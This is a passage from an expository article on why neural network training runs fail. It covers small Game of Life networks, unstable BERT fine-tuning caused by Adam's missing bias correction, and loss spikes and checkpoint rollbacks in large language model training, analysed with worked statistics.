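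| 2026 | SiLU | 15 of 16 | 70% to nearly 100% |
| 2026 | PReLU | 124 of 128 | 92% to 99% |
| 2026 | PolyKAN | 128 of 128 | 97% to 100% |

The intervals for the 2020 and 2024 ReLU results do not overlap, so the details of training matter even when the activation function stays the same. The 2026 ReLU result adds little because 16 runs would all fail 46% of the time if the true success rate were 4.7%.

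ReLU's flat side, which also trapped the small XOR networks, probably causes some of the failures here. The minimal network has only one unit in its second layer, and both of that unit's inputs are never negative. If its two weights and its constant all start out negative, it returns zero on every patch, and no gradient reaches the units before it. When all three are drawn at random, this happens in one run out of eight. Those runs are certain to fail with ReLU, and PReLU avoids this problem, but they account for only a small part of the 95% of runs that failed.

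Ahmed and Davis emphasise the shape of the rule. As the number of live neighbours rises, the correct output goes from dead to alive and back to dead, whereas ReLU never decreases. A quadratic can rise and fall by itself, so it suits the rule. But shape alone can't easily explain the other results. PReLU with a fixed positive slope never decreases either, yet it succeeded more than half the time, and tanh failed in every run in one study but worked in 89% in the other. An activation function evidently has to suit the learning rate, the data and the other layers as well as the task.

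### Scale as the remedy

Springer and Kenyon concluded that networks should grow larger to learn complex problems, although they acknowledged that this would take more money and energy. The later results show that extra width is one of several remedies and that one-step prediction does not need it. They also weaken the lottery interpretation. The chance of a lucky start depends on both the starting weights and the whole training procedure, so luck explains little when a procedure can succeed from nearly any start.

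Choosing better data can have a similar effect. Bibin and Dereventsov designed a single 64 × 64 training board with a symmetrical layout and informative patterns. To predict two steps, they applied the same 23-weight network twice. The designed board raised the success rate from 44% to 81% with tanh and Adam, and from 8% to 25% with ReLU.

These improvements depended on knowledge of the task or on trying many alternatives, but widening the network requires less of both. In *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks*, Gilpin (2018) trained networks on 2,560 rules of the same general kind as the Game of Life, most of them arbitrary. His networks had 12 hidden layers of 100 units, or more than 100,000 weights, and training succeeded for every rule he studied. Narrower networks did not succeed consistently. The wider networks were thousands of times larger than one step of the Game of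 Life requires, but he did not have to redesign them for each rule.

These results leave open how to train minimal networks to make longer predictions. Bibin and Dereventsov found no minimal network that learned to predict three or more steps with any optimiser or data they tried, and Ahmed and Davis did not attempt predictions that long.

### Testing every pattern

A one-step network's output for a cell depends on nine inputs, each 0 or 1, so there are 2^9 = 512 possible patterns. Because the weights are the same at every position, a network that is right on all 512 patterns is right on every board of any size. This makes it unnecessary to test all 2^1,024 possible states of a 32 × 32 board. The hand-built network needed only 18 checks because it gives all eight neighbours the same weight. Training does not guarantee this symmetry, so a trained network needs all 512 checks.

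In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025) trained a circuit of logic gates, instead of a conventional network, on a grid containing all 512 patterns of a cell and its eight neighbors. During training, each gate is a blend of the 16 possible two-input operations, and the finished circuit uses the most probable one. The finished circuit made no errors on the training data, and because those data included every possible case, it will also follow the rule perfectly on any other board.

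Complete data are also necessary for learning an arbitrary rule. As Gilpin points out, such a rule can assign any output to any pattern, so the other 511 patterns give no information about a missing one. The Game of Life has a simpler structure, so a network can learn it from fewer patterns if it happens to learn to count neighbours, and testing it on all 512 patterns shows whether it did.

The number of patterns to check grows very quickly with the number of steps. Influence spreads by one cell in each direction per step, so a cell's state after n steps depends on a square of (2n + 1)² cells. The times below assume a computer that checks a billion patterns per second.

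| Steps | Cells that matter | Patterns | Time to check all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2^9 = 512 | under a millionth of a second |
| 2 | 25 | 2^25, about 34 million | 0.03 seconds |
| 3 | 49 | 2^49, about 560 trillion | 6.5 days |
| 4 | 81 | 2^81, about 2.4 × 10^24 | 77 million years |
| 5 | 121 | 2^121, about 2.7 × 10^36 | 8 × 10^19 years |

These counts are for cells away from the edges of the board. For one step, the 512 patterns also cover cells at the edge, which behave like any cell with dead neighbours on one side. For more steps, edge cells need separate cases. Suppose three cells in a row are alive along the top edge and all others are dead. With room above them, the row would turn into a vertical line of three and then back into the same row. At the edge, no cell above the row can come alive, so the first step leaves only two live cells and the second leaves none. After two steps,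 the middle cell is therefore dead at the edge but would be alive elsewhere, even though the starting pattern around it is the same. If a two-step network treats everything beyond the board as zero, edges and corners add about 133,000 cases to the 34 million.

Following Dijkstra's advice to look inside the mechanism could avoid the growth in the number of patterns to test. If a five-step network consists of five one-step blocks, and each block passes the 512-pattern test, the whole network must be correct, provided that it rounds the values between blocks to 0 or 1. The network that Bibin and Dereventsov applied repeatedly has only one block to check. In an ordinary five-step network, however, training scores only the final board. The middle layers need not represent the boards in between, so the network may not contain correct one-step blocks.

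### What random boards can miss

Researchers usually test on random boards instead of all patterns. Whether this works depends on how the boards are generated. With density drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability that a patch matches a particular pattern with k live cells is

k!(9 − k)! / 10!

The 252 rarest patterns have four or five live cells, and each has a probability of 1/1,260. A test of 1,000 independent patches has a 45% chance of missing any given one of them and would miss about 114 on average. But Springer and Kenyon's million boards contain about a billion patches, so each one-step pattern should appear hundreds of thousands of times.

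At a fixed density of 0.95, the same number of boards is far too few. The all-dead pattern then has a probability of 0.05^9, or about 2 in a trillion, so a million boards would have only about a 0.2% chance of containing it. A network that wrongly brought cells to life in empty space would almost certainly pass such a test, then fail on nearly any board that a player would draw, since those boards are mostly empty. Training at this density also failed in every run, with every activation function that Ahmed and Davis tried, because most batches of boards had no live cells left after one step.

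Even with a sensible density of live cells, test boards can miss many two-step patterns. Bibin and Dereventsov tested each network on 100 boards of 100 × 100 cells. These contain a million patches, which can cover at most 3% of the 34 million two-step patterns. A network that passes may well have learned the rule, but because most patterns are untested, that conclusion depends on how such networks tend to generalise.

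Ahmed and Davis judged success on 304 boards of 32 × 32 cells, some hand-picked and others produced by running the game from random starts. They stopped training once a network had predicted every cell correctly at two consecutive checks. The boards contain about 311,000 patches of 3 × 3 cells, easily enough to include all 512 possible patterns if each were equally common. But overcrowded cells die as the game runs, which makes crowded patches rarer, so some patterns may be missing. A network with 28 or 34 trainable parameters has little room to learn exceptions, so most of the successful networks probably learned the exact rule. Testing each one on all 512 patterns would prove whether it did.

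## Failed runs in fine-tuning BERT

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers who adapted the language model BERT to small tasks often got networks that did no better than guessing. They usually trained again with a different seed and reported the best result. Most of the failures came from a missing correction in the optimiser, combined with too few training steps. The larger of the two standard versions of BERT failed often while the smaller was stable, whereas in the XOR and Game of Life experiments larger networks trained more reliably.

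### Pre-training and fine-tuning

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described a network that learns about language in general before it learns any particular task. This first stage, called pre-training, used about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia and needed no human labels. They selected 15% of the words and word fragments, hid most of these, and trained the network to recover the originals. They also trained it to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source.

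Fine-tuning uses labelled examples to adapt the pre-trained network to one task. The developer replaces the output layer with a new one with random weights, then trains the whole network for a few epochs (passes through the data). In the larger version of BERT, which has 24 layers and 340 million weights, the new layer for a yes-or-no task has only 2,048 weights. The seed determines only the initial values of these new weights, the order of the examples, and which units are randomly switched off at each training step.

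In a typical task, called RTE, the network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. RTE has only about 2,500 training pairs, and a network that always gives the more common answer is right 53% of the time.

### Restarting and keeping the best run

Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning the larger BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they restarted it several times and kept the network that scored best on development data, which are labelled examples set aside for comparing candidates. Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, did the same with more restarts, running 20 for each small task and 100 before submitting a network for the final test.

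Phang and colleagues also plotted the scores of all 20 runs, and some were close to random guessing. Training BERT on a larger labelled task before the small one made such runs rarer. For example, the number fell from five to one when the small task was classifying film reviews with 5,000 training examples. A difference of that size would arise by chance about 18% of the time, but they saw a similar pattern across tasks.

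In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained with 50 seeds using the common optimiser, and 48% of the RTE runs failed, scoring below 55%. The 95% interval for that rate is about 34% to 63%. If 48% of runs fail, five restarts will all fail 2.5% of the time, and 20 restarts will all fail about once in 2.4 million times. Restarting was an effective way to get a usable network, but the best run's score did not show that nearly half the others had failed.

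In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) measured the variation between runs by fine-tuning BERT 2,100 times across four tasks. For each of the three smaller tasks, they combined 25 sets of starting weights for the output layer with 25 data orders. The two sources of randomness contributed about equally to the spread in scores. On RTE and a paraphrase-recognition task, most runs with the worst seeds did no better than guessing. The best of the 625 RTE runs scored 77.3%, compared with about 70% in earlier publications, although part of that gain reflects luck on the particular development examples.

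Many failures were visible early, so Dodge and colleagues proposed abandoning weak runs partway through. With enough computing time for 20 full runs on the paraphrase task, the best plan they found was to start 41 runs and, after 30% of training, continue only the 11 most promising. Stopping weak runs early makes restarting more efficient but does not explain why runs fail.

Dodge and colleagues described failed runs as those whose final score was close to the score for always guessing the most common class. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, made this a criterion by defining a run as failed if its final accuracy is no higher than that score. This counts a run as failed only if it learned essentially nothing useful. An RTE network with 54% accuracy, for example, is not a failed run.

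### Two explanations that did not hold up

Mosbach and colleagues trained the larger BERT with 25 seeds per setting and tested two popular explanations for the failures. One was catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. *Mixout* (Lee, Cho and Kang, 2019) had seemed to support this explanation, because it made fine-tuning more stable by randomly mixing the pre-trained weights back in during training.

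To test whether forgetting caused the failures, Mosbach and colleagues measured how well three failed and three successful RTE networks could still predict hidden words. Both groups had got worse, the failed networks much more so. Resetting the top 10 or so of the 24 layers to their pre-trained weights was often enough to restore the ability. But the failed networks had not learned the new task either. Their training loss stayed near 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, the loss of a network that gives both answers a probability of one half. Since these networks never learned the new task, learning it cannot have displaced the old skill, and the forgetting was evidently a result of the failure rather than its cause.

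The other explanation was that small datasets make training unstable. Developers normally trained for three epochs whatever the size of the dataset, so a small dataset also meant few training steps. To separate the two effects, Mosbach and colleagues first cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each. Three epochs then took about 190 steps at 16 examples per step, and many more runs failed than with the full datasets. They next trained on the same examples for as many steps as the full dataset would have taken, about 1,600 for CoLA, a task about recognising grammatical sentences. Only one of the 25 CoLA runs failed, and none failed on the other two tasks.

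They repeated the comparison on a set of science questions. With 1,000 examples and three epochs, the mean accuracy was 69.8%, with a standard deviation across seeds of 17.9 points. Training for 71 epochs instead raised the mean to 87.5% and reduced the standard deviation to 0.9 points, so having few examples did not make training unreliable. It did limit how much the network learned, since the full dataset gave a mean of 95.1%.

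The experiment does not show that the number of steps matters by itself, because longer runs also raise the learning rate more gradually. Fine-tuning usually begins with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero over the first 10% of steps. This takes 19 steps in a run of 190 and 160 steps in a run of 1,600.

### Vanishing gradients

In backpropagation, the signal that reaches an early layer has passed through all the later ones. If each of 24 layers reduced it by 30%, only about one part in 5,000 would remain. Researchers call this a vanishing gradient, and it leaves the early layers with almost no signal to change.

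Mosbach and colleagues compared the gradients in one failed and one successful RTE run. In the failed run, the gradients were large in the top layers but tiny in the lower ones throughout training. In the successful run, they were also small at first, but began to grow after about 70 steps and became nearly 100 times as large as in the failed run. Similar comparisons for RoBERTa and ALBERT, two later models based on BERT, showed the same pattern. This also explains the pattern of forgetting, since the top layers of a failed network kept changing while the rest hardly changed.

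Developers who train a network from scratch can often prevent vanishing gradients by choosing the scale of the random starting weights. They cannot do this in fine-tuning because the starting weights hold what the network learned in pre-training. The remaining option is to control the early steps so that training does not enter a region where the gradients vanish.

### Adam's missing correction

The early steps were too large because BERT's version of Adam left out part of the algorithm. With the usual settings, Adam's running average of a weight's slopes keeps 90% of its old value at each step and adds 10% of the new slope. Its running average of the squared slopes keeps 99.9% and adds 0.1% of the new squared slope. Both averages start at zero, so both are too low at first, but by different proportions.

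Suppose the first slope is g, a positive number. The first average becomes 0.1g, and the square root of the second becomes √0.001 × g, or about 0.0316g. Their ratio, which sets the size of the step, is 3.16, when it should be 1. Standard Adam compensates by multiplying the learning rate at step t by

√(1 − 0.999^t) / (1 − 0.9^t)

This is the bias correction. The table gives its value at several steps, and how many times too large a step is without it.

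| Step | Correction factor | Size of uncorrected step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.316 | 3.2 times too large |
| 12 | 0.152 | 6.6 times too large |
| 47 | 0.216 | 4.6 times too large |
| 468 | 0.61 | 1.6 times too large |
| 3,000 | 0.97 | 1.03 times too large |

The error is largest at step 12, but the steps remain too large throughout a three-epoch RTE run, which has 468 steps at 16 examples per step. Warm-up reduces the damage at the start, but it ends at step 47, when the learning rate reaches its intended peak of 0.00002. At that point, without the correction, the weights change as if the rate were about 0.00009.

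Devlin and colleagues used Adam without the correction, and Zhang and colleagues documented that several popular software libraries copied this version. The omission did little harm on large datasets. On a task with 392,000 examples, which takes about 37,000 steps, Zhang and colleagues found that the correction made no significant difference to accuracy. On small datasets, adding it greatly reduced the spread in results between random seeds.

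A high learning rate can also make the steps too large and cause runs to fail. Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, used corrected Adam but deliberately raised the learning rate, to 0.00005 for BERT and 0.00003 for RoBERTa. In each group of 20 runs, between 9 and 13 failed. The range that Devlin and colleagues originally searched included 0.00005. The correction therefore helps by keeping the steps small, and a developer can lose that benefit by choosing a higher rate.

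### Results of the remedy

Mosbach and colleagues recommended using corrected Adam with a small learning rate and training for many more steps. They kept the peak rate at 0.00002 and trained for 20 epochs instead of three. The table compares the original recipe with theirs over 25 seeds. A perfect score is 100, and a network that always gives the same answer scores 0 on CoLA.

| Task | Mean, original | Mean, new | Standard deviation, original | Standard deviation, new |
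|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 | 67.3 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Paraphrases | 84.0 | 90.3 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| CoLA | 45.6 | 62.1 | 25.6 | 1.8 |

These summaries are enough to estimate how many runs failed. An RTE network that gives every pair the same answer scores either 53% or 47%. If no run scored below 47%, the mean of 50.9% and best score of 67.5% imply that at least 11 of the 25 runs failed under the original recipe. For CoLA, six runs at zero and 19 averaging 60 would reproduce both the mean and the standard deviation.

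Under the new recipe, none of the 25 runs on each of the three tasks failed. A single RTE run at 53% would have raised the standard deviation to at least 2.9, above the observed 2.7, and a failed run on either of the other tasks would have put it much further above the observed value. By the zero-failure bound, the failure rate for each task could still be as high as 11%.

Comparing only the best runs would have hidden much of this improvement. Mosbach and colleagues also tested the mixing method of Lee and colleagues, and its best RTE run scored 74.4%, against 71.1% for the new recipe. But its mean was lower, at 65.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points. A developer who keeps only the best of many runs might reasonably prefer the mixing method, but the new recipe is the better choice for a developer who can train only once. Each run of the new recipe takes nearly seven times as long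 as the original, which is still only a third of the time needed for 20 restarts.

Zhang and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions, reporting that failed BERT runs disappeared after they corrected Adam, trained for longer, and reinitialized the top few layers with random weights. These changes had overlapping effects, so longer training could eventually make up for the missing correction. The same measures worked less well on some other models. With corrected Adam, RoBERTa's RTE scores had a standard deviation of 12.1 points over 20 seeds, which fell to 1.4 when the top layers were also reinitialized. For ELECTRA, another relative of BERT, the standard deviation on CoLA was about 20 points with or without reinitialization. Two complete failures in 20 runs would account for a spread that large.

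### Differences between successful runs

Successful runs still varied in accuracy after failed runs were eliminated. Mosbach and colleagues compared 450 RTE networks trained with various seeds and settings, and found that networks with almost the same training loss could differ noticeably in accuracy on the development data. Better optimisation cannot remove this variation, because the networks already fit their training examples about equally well. Overfitting does not seem to explain it, since accuracy did not fall even when training loss was as low as 0.00001.

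Some of the variation may come from the small size of the development set, which has only 278 pairs. The remaining standard deviation of 2.7 points corresponds to seven or eight pairs, and two networks that would do equally well on a very large test could easily differ by that much on a small one. Du and Nguyen point out that networks with identical scores can also differ, because they may be right about different examples.

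### Evidence from a 2026 model

Training runs of a much larger model may still split into good and bad groups. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained a model with 35 billion weights, which operates websites from screenshots, to correct particular mistakes. Unlike BERT fine-tuning, their method combines rewards with imitation of a second model's corrections. In the hardest case they studied repeatedly, the model had to click a filter for remote jobs. Over ten runs, the share of relevant screens on which it did so clustered around 0.09 and 0.80.

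Sahu and Pandey applied a dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from a distribution with a single peak. The p-value was 0.07, meaning that single-peaked data would depart at least this far about 7% of the time. They treat this as grounds for rejecting a single peak, but it is above the conventional threshold of 0.05. A model with two peaks fit the results considerably better, but the evidence for two distinct groups is weak because it comes from only ten runs of one task. It is clearer that some runs went badly. They classed seven runs in a set of 23 as catastrophic failures, which gives a 95% interval of 13% to 53% for the failure rate.

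Across three tasks, the seed explained at most 10% of the variance. On the hardest task, nearly half the variance came from differences between the collected batches of training data, and much of the rest appeared between runs with the same data and seed. One configuration scored 0.05, then 0.86 when retrained. Collapses also depended on the model and the task. A different model with 7 billion weights learned the same click without any collapses, and the larger model reliably learned to stop after completing an order, with a mean of 0.97 over five runs.

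In an earlier draft, Sahu and Pandey reported no correct clicks in 14 attempts and concluded that training could not teach the model to use the filter. They withdrew the claim after repeating the training with five seeds, which gave success rates from 0 to 0.86, with a mean of 0.53.

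## Discarded stretches of training in large language models

Training a large language model is too expensive for developers to do it with twenty random seeds and keep the best result, so they usually carry out the full-size run once and fix problems along the way. When the loss jumps and stays high, they return to a saved copy of the network, train again from there, and discard the steps in between. The finished model's loss curve omits those steps, so it can look much steadier than the training was.

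The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documented such repairs in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six language models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights. The largest uses about 23 billion of its weights for each token (a word or word fragment). Its pre-training took 450,000 steps of 33.6 million tokens each, or 15.1 trillion tokens. Twenty restarts, as some researchers used for BERT, would have taken about 300 trillion tokens.

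### Checkpoints and the loss monitor

The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. It deleted most of the older ones, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps for evaluation. If a processor failed, software relaunched the run from the latest valid checkpoint, so a hardware fault typically erased no more than 250 steps of training.

Every 30 minutes, a separate program read the loss at each step over the previous 35 minutes. If ten consecutive steps all had a loss above 0.97 and at least one exceeded 1.2, it resumed the run from the last regular checkpoint before the loss rose. The first condition rules out brief jumps, and the second rules out a long but slight rise. A looser test, with windows of five steps and thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, triggered only a notification to the engineers.

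Fixed thresholds like these suit only one range of losses. The team trained the 375B model in two phases with different data mixtures. The loss averaged 0.88 at the end of the first phase but 0.98 at the end of the second, so a floor of 0.97 would have ruled out very little by then. *K2-Horizon* notes that engineers must reset the thresholds when the normal loss changes.

### Counting the spikes

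To compare runs with different losses, the team measured each step against the recent past of the same run:

z = (loss − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here m is the median loss over a trailing window covering 1% of the run, and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of those losses from the running median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the fluctuations follow a normal distribution. Medians work well here because a few extreme values hardly affect them. A spike episode starts when z exceeds 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps.

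In one example, the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, a z of about 15. A typical fluctuation was therefore about 0.012, and a rise of 0.06 was enough to count as a spike. The jump was far too short to trigger the monitor, and training continued unaffected. Half of the first-phase episodes lasted four steps or fewer.

The table gives the counts for all six models. The kept path is the chain of training segments that led to the final model. A rollback here means going back more than 250 steps. *K2-Horizon* calls a shorter rewind a restart.

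| Model | Steps | Spikes on kept path | Spikes on discarded branches | Discarded share | Spikes in first 40% of run | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3% | 91% | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 0.4% | 46% | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 21% | 43% | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 52% | 13 | 2,747 |
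| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 9% | 67% | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 69% | 49% | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 35% | 62% | 11 | 3,761 |

In the first phase of the 375B model's training, 184 of 267 spike episodes (69%) were on discarded branches, compared with 38 of 109 (35%) in the second. The team rolled this model back 40 times, 35 of them after a spike. The largest of these rollbacks discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens.

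Neither size nor data alone explains the differences. The 7B model was far less stable than the 32B model, although both saw exactly the same data at every step. The 3.7B and 36B models also shared their data, and the smaller one had nearly seven times as many spikes. The learning rate may have mattered in the first pair, since the 7B model's was twice the 32B model's. But the 3.7B and 36B models had the same peak learning rate and differed in design.

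Later training of the 375B model was more stable. The run needed 30 restarts and three rollbacks over another 57,000 steps, which used more carefully chosen data and mostly lower learning rates. Reinforcement learning, which followed, can fail in different ways.

### More than forty attempts at one stretch

The hardest stretch began near step 199,555 of the first phase, when the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and the loss spiked again at almost the same place. Of ten such attempts, six reached step 199,538, and in five of those the loss spiked there or within four steps.

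The engineers then went back to step 196,000. The run passed the difficult point without a spike, and so did four later attempts that started at step 199,500. But new spikes appeared near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and again near step 200,520. The engineers resumed the run from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times, but it got past this stretch only after they rolled back to step 200,000.

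The monitor can resume from the same checkpoint any number of times. The team chose not to set a limit because repeated failures at one step alert an engineer, who decides how far to go back. Going back further lets the network reach the difficult stretch with slightly different weights. If the replays used the same data, as seems likely, no batch could have caused the spike by itself. Chance also played some part, since one of the six attempts passed step 199,538. Parallel processors can add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny rounding differences may grow over many steps.

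This stretch also affects the totals, because the spike count includes every replay. If forty attempts from step 200,500 each produced a spike, those forty spikes make up 22% of the 184 on discarded branches. Without them, the discarded share in the first phase would be 63% instead of 69%.

The share of spikes on discarded branches differs from the share of computation discarded. Each of those forty attempts ran for only about 20 steps before the loss jumped. If they stopped soon afterwards, all forty together used about 800 steps, a fifth as many as the deepest rollback discarded. The table puts only loose limits on the total number of steps discarded in rollbacks. Each rollback discarded more than 250 steps but no more than the deepest in its phase, so the 40 rollbacks together discarded between about 17,000 and 164,000 steps. That is 4% to 36% of the 450,000 steps on the kept path, not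 counting restarts.

### How a step can overshoot

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, compares a loss spike to a ball thrown out of a valley that is steeper in some places than in others. The two-weight network from the first section has such a valley. Its loss is (2vw − 6)², and the valley floor is the set of pairs with vw = 3, where the loss is zero.

The curvature is the rate at which the slope changes as the weights move. Across this valley floor it is 8(v² + w²), which is 48 where v and w are equal, but 80 at v = 1 and w = 3. Near the floor, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the floor by about

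1 − learning rate × curvature

If the learning rate times the curvature is between 1 and 2, the step overshoots the floor but ends closer to it than it started. If the product exceeds 2, each step ends further away than it started. At a learning rate of 0.03, the product is 1.44 where the weights are equal and 2.4 where v = 1 and w = 3.

Suppose training starts very close to a minimum, at v = 1 and w = 3.01, where the loss is 0.0004. The error then changes sign and grows in size by about 40% at every step.

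| Step | Loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.38 |
| 14 | 4.4 |
| 17 | 11.2 |
| 20 | 1.0 |
| 22 | 0.30 |
| 27 | 0.01 |

The large steps also move the weights along the valley until they settle near v = 1.27 and w = 2.36. The curvature there is about 57 and its product with the learning rate is 1.7, so later steps converge. The network trains on the same example throughout, so a spike does not require unusual data. In this case the spike does no lasting harm, because the loss returns to zero in a less steep part of the valley.

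Farid describes the mechanism as exact for a two-weight model but untested at large scale. But real networks often train close to the threshold, a curvature of 2 divided by the learning rate, without a spike. In experiments that Farid reviews, the largest curvature rises to the threshold and then stays near it while the loss continues to fall. In his own small language model, several curvatures were 5% to 14% above the threshold, and training did not diverge. Crossing the threshold in one direction is therefore not enough to predict a spike.

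An early warning of a spike would let engineers lower the learning rate in time. The K2 Team tested whether the overall size of the gradient could provide one. A rise of one standard deviation over the last ten steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike, but earlier changes had no measurable effect. The late rise may be the start of the spike itself.

### Other proposed causes

*K2-Horizon* mentions aggressive learning rates and a delay in Adam, the optimiser. If the slopes suddenly grow, Adam's running average of their squares can catch up more slowly than its running average of the slopes themselves, and the steps become too large. When the average of the squares keeps 99.9% of its old value at each step, a sudden tenfold rise in a steady slope makes the steps up to five times too large. The K2 Team's setting of 95% limits the excess to about 11% in this simple case, so the delay alone does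 not convincingly explain the spikes in its models.

Rounding is another suspected cause of loss spikes. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) studied the scores a language model gives to each possible next token in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*. Only the differences between scores affect the predicted probabilities, so adding the same amount to every score should change nothing. But a common 16-bit number format can represent only even whole numbers between 256 and 512. Scores of 300.3 and 301.1 become 300 and 302, so the difference grows from 0.8 to 2. Adam can make the average score drift to large values, where these errors are greatest.

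In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a model with 28 million weights diverged sooner when they computed the scores with lower precision, and remained stable with 32-bit numbers. Using a different optimiser for the output layer prevented the drift and the failure, even at low precision. This is good evidence that rounding can cause one kind of spike, a slow divergence late in training that never recovers. But they used high learning rates, up to 0.1 for the 28-million-weight model and higher elsewhere, to reproduce in small models what happens in larger ones. The peak learning rate for the 375B model was 0.00014, so its spikes may have had other causes.

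Developers have also blamed particular batches of data. Chen and colleagues studied a different kind of spike, which is fast and temporary. They skipped the batches that triggered it and restored the optimiser's earlier state, but this only postponed later spikes. A small change to the network's normalisation layers, which control the size of internal values, greatly reduced these spikes in five matched pairs of runs, so data can evidently trigger a spike without being the underlying weakness.

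### Earlier public records

Public accounts of large training runs show that rollbacks were once largely manual. In 2022, Meta published the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights. When the loss diverged, Meta's engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate. Chen and colleagues list skipping data near a loss spike as another common remedy, and note that these remedies all treat the symptoms rather than the cause.

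The K2 Team had automated much of this by the time of *K2-V2* (2025), which describes a model with 70 billion weights, trained for 1.25 million steps. The team's monitor used the same two conditions, a high minimum and a higher peak, and rolled training back only for wide spikes. The team let narrow spikes pass because they often correct themselves and each rollback wastes computation.

The vast majority of spikes in that run came in the first 40% of training. In the newer models, apart from the smallest, only 43% to 67% did, which is much closer to an even spread. *K2-Horizon* suggests that the learning rate explains the difference. The 70-billion-weight model's rate fell gradually to 1% of its peak, while the newer 32B model stayed at the same peak rate throughout pre-training. The smallest model, at 0.9B, was the only new one with a falling rate, and it had 91% of its spikes in the first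 40%. This supports the explanation, but there is only one run of each model, and the models also differ in size and data.

### Fifty complete runs

Rollbacks make it hard to know what would have happened without intervention, but small models allow a more direct check. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Together with five existing runs, this gave ten runs at each size, each with a different seed and trained for 143,000 steps.

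A run counted as an outlier if its accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the mean of the ten runs of that size. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, both at the largest size, 410 million weights, and they were also the only runs with loss spikes. The 95% interval for the outlier rate across all fifty runs is about 0.5% to 14%. For the largest size alone, two out of ten gives an interval of 3% to 56%, so the results are weak evidence of how common such runs would be in bigger models.

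The definition also compares runs only with one another. If three of ten runs had failed equally badly and the rest had done equally well, each failure would have been about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, too close to count as an outlier. The loss curves provide separate evidence that the other 48 runs were stable.

The weight statistics of the two bad runs diverged from those of the other runs long before their accuracy fell. Stopping such runs early, as Dodge and colleagues did with BERT, would save computation. But van der Wal and colleagues could not reliably predict final accuracy until at least 120,000 steps, when 84% of the training was complete.

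### Whether recovered spikes do lasting harm

The runs in *PolyPythias* suggest that spikes and poor results occur together, but not that one caused the other. The weights had already started to behave differently before the spikes, so an earlier problem could have caused both. *K2-V2* reports that wide spikes sometimes hurt performance on later tasks, which is why the team rolled them back, but it gives no measurements with this claim.

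Short spikes seem less serious. The training kept for the 375B model still includes 154 spike episodes, and the model performed competitively with others of similar size. But nobody knows how well it would have performed without them. A proper test would continue training two copies from the same checkpoint, one through the spike and one avoiding it, compare the finished models, and repeat this with several pairs. At this scale, the test would cost nearly as much as training several more models.

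The K2 Team recorded a clear short-term benefit from one rollback. Starting at step 84,114, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps, and was still too high more than 400 steps after the spike began. The team resumed from step 82,001, and the new branch went through the same steps without a similar rise. The rollback avoided the spike but discarded about 2,500 steps of training, and the abandoned branch might eventually have recovered too.

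### What selection by loss removes

A finished model that has come through many rollbacks has passed one kind of selection. Its developers abandoned branches on which the average loss rose sharply and stayed high. This removes networks that have lost much of their general ability to predict text, and it can save a run that would otherwise never recover. It does not choose the best of many independent networks, as restarting BERT did, because there is only one main run. (A developer may also withhold a finished model after safety tests, but those examine its behaviour rather than its training loss.)

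Rare faults have almost no effect on the average loss. Suppose a fault adds 5 to the loss on one token in 100,000, so the model gives the right token about 1/150 of the probability it should. The average rises by 0.00005, far below the typical fluctuation of 0.012 in the example above, though a user who depended on the affected tokens might notice the fault immediately. To raise the average by 0.06 and count as a spike, the fault would have to affect more than 1% of all tokens.

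Low loss also means that the model's predictions match the training data, including its mistakes. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2 Team's pre-training data were synthetic, and the team did not check most of them for correctness. The team argued that a worked solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of useful tokens, and that discarding it would reduce variety. This may be sensible, but if the same mistake is common in the data, training rewards the model for repeating it. A rollback cannot correct this, because the loss rises when the model departs from the data.

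Some broad changes in performance also don't show up in the loss. At one checkpoint of the 3.7B model, accuracy fell by about 28 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and reasoning and by about 15 on school mathematics. The loss showed no spike, and both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team evaluated. The model may have changed how it wrote its answers rather than lost ability. *K2-V2* attributes part of the earlier instability in mathematics scores to formatting changes that confused the scoring program. Even so, a developer who had stopped training at that checkpoint based on loss alone would have released a model that did much worse on the tests.

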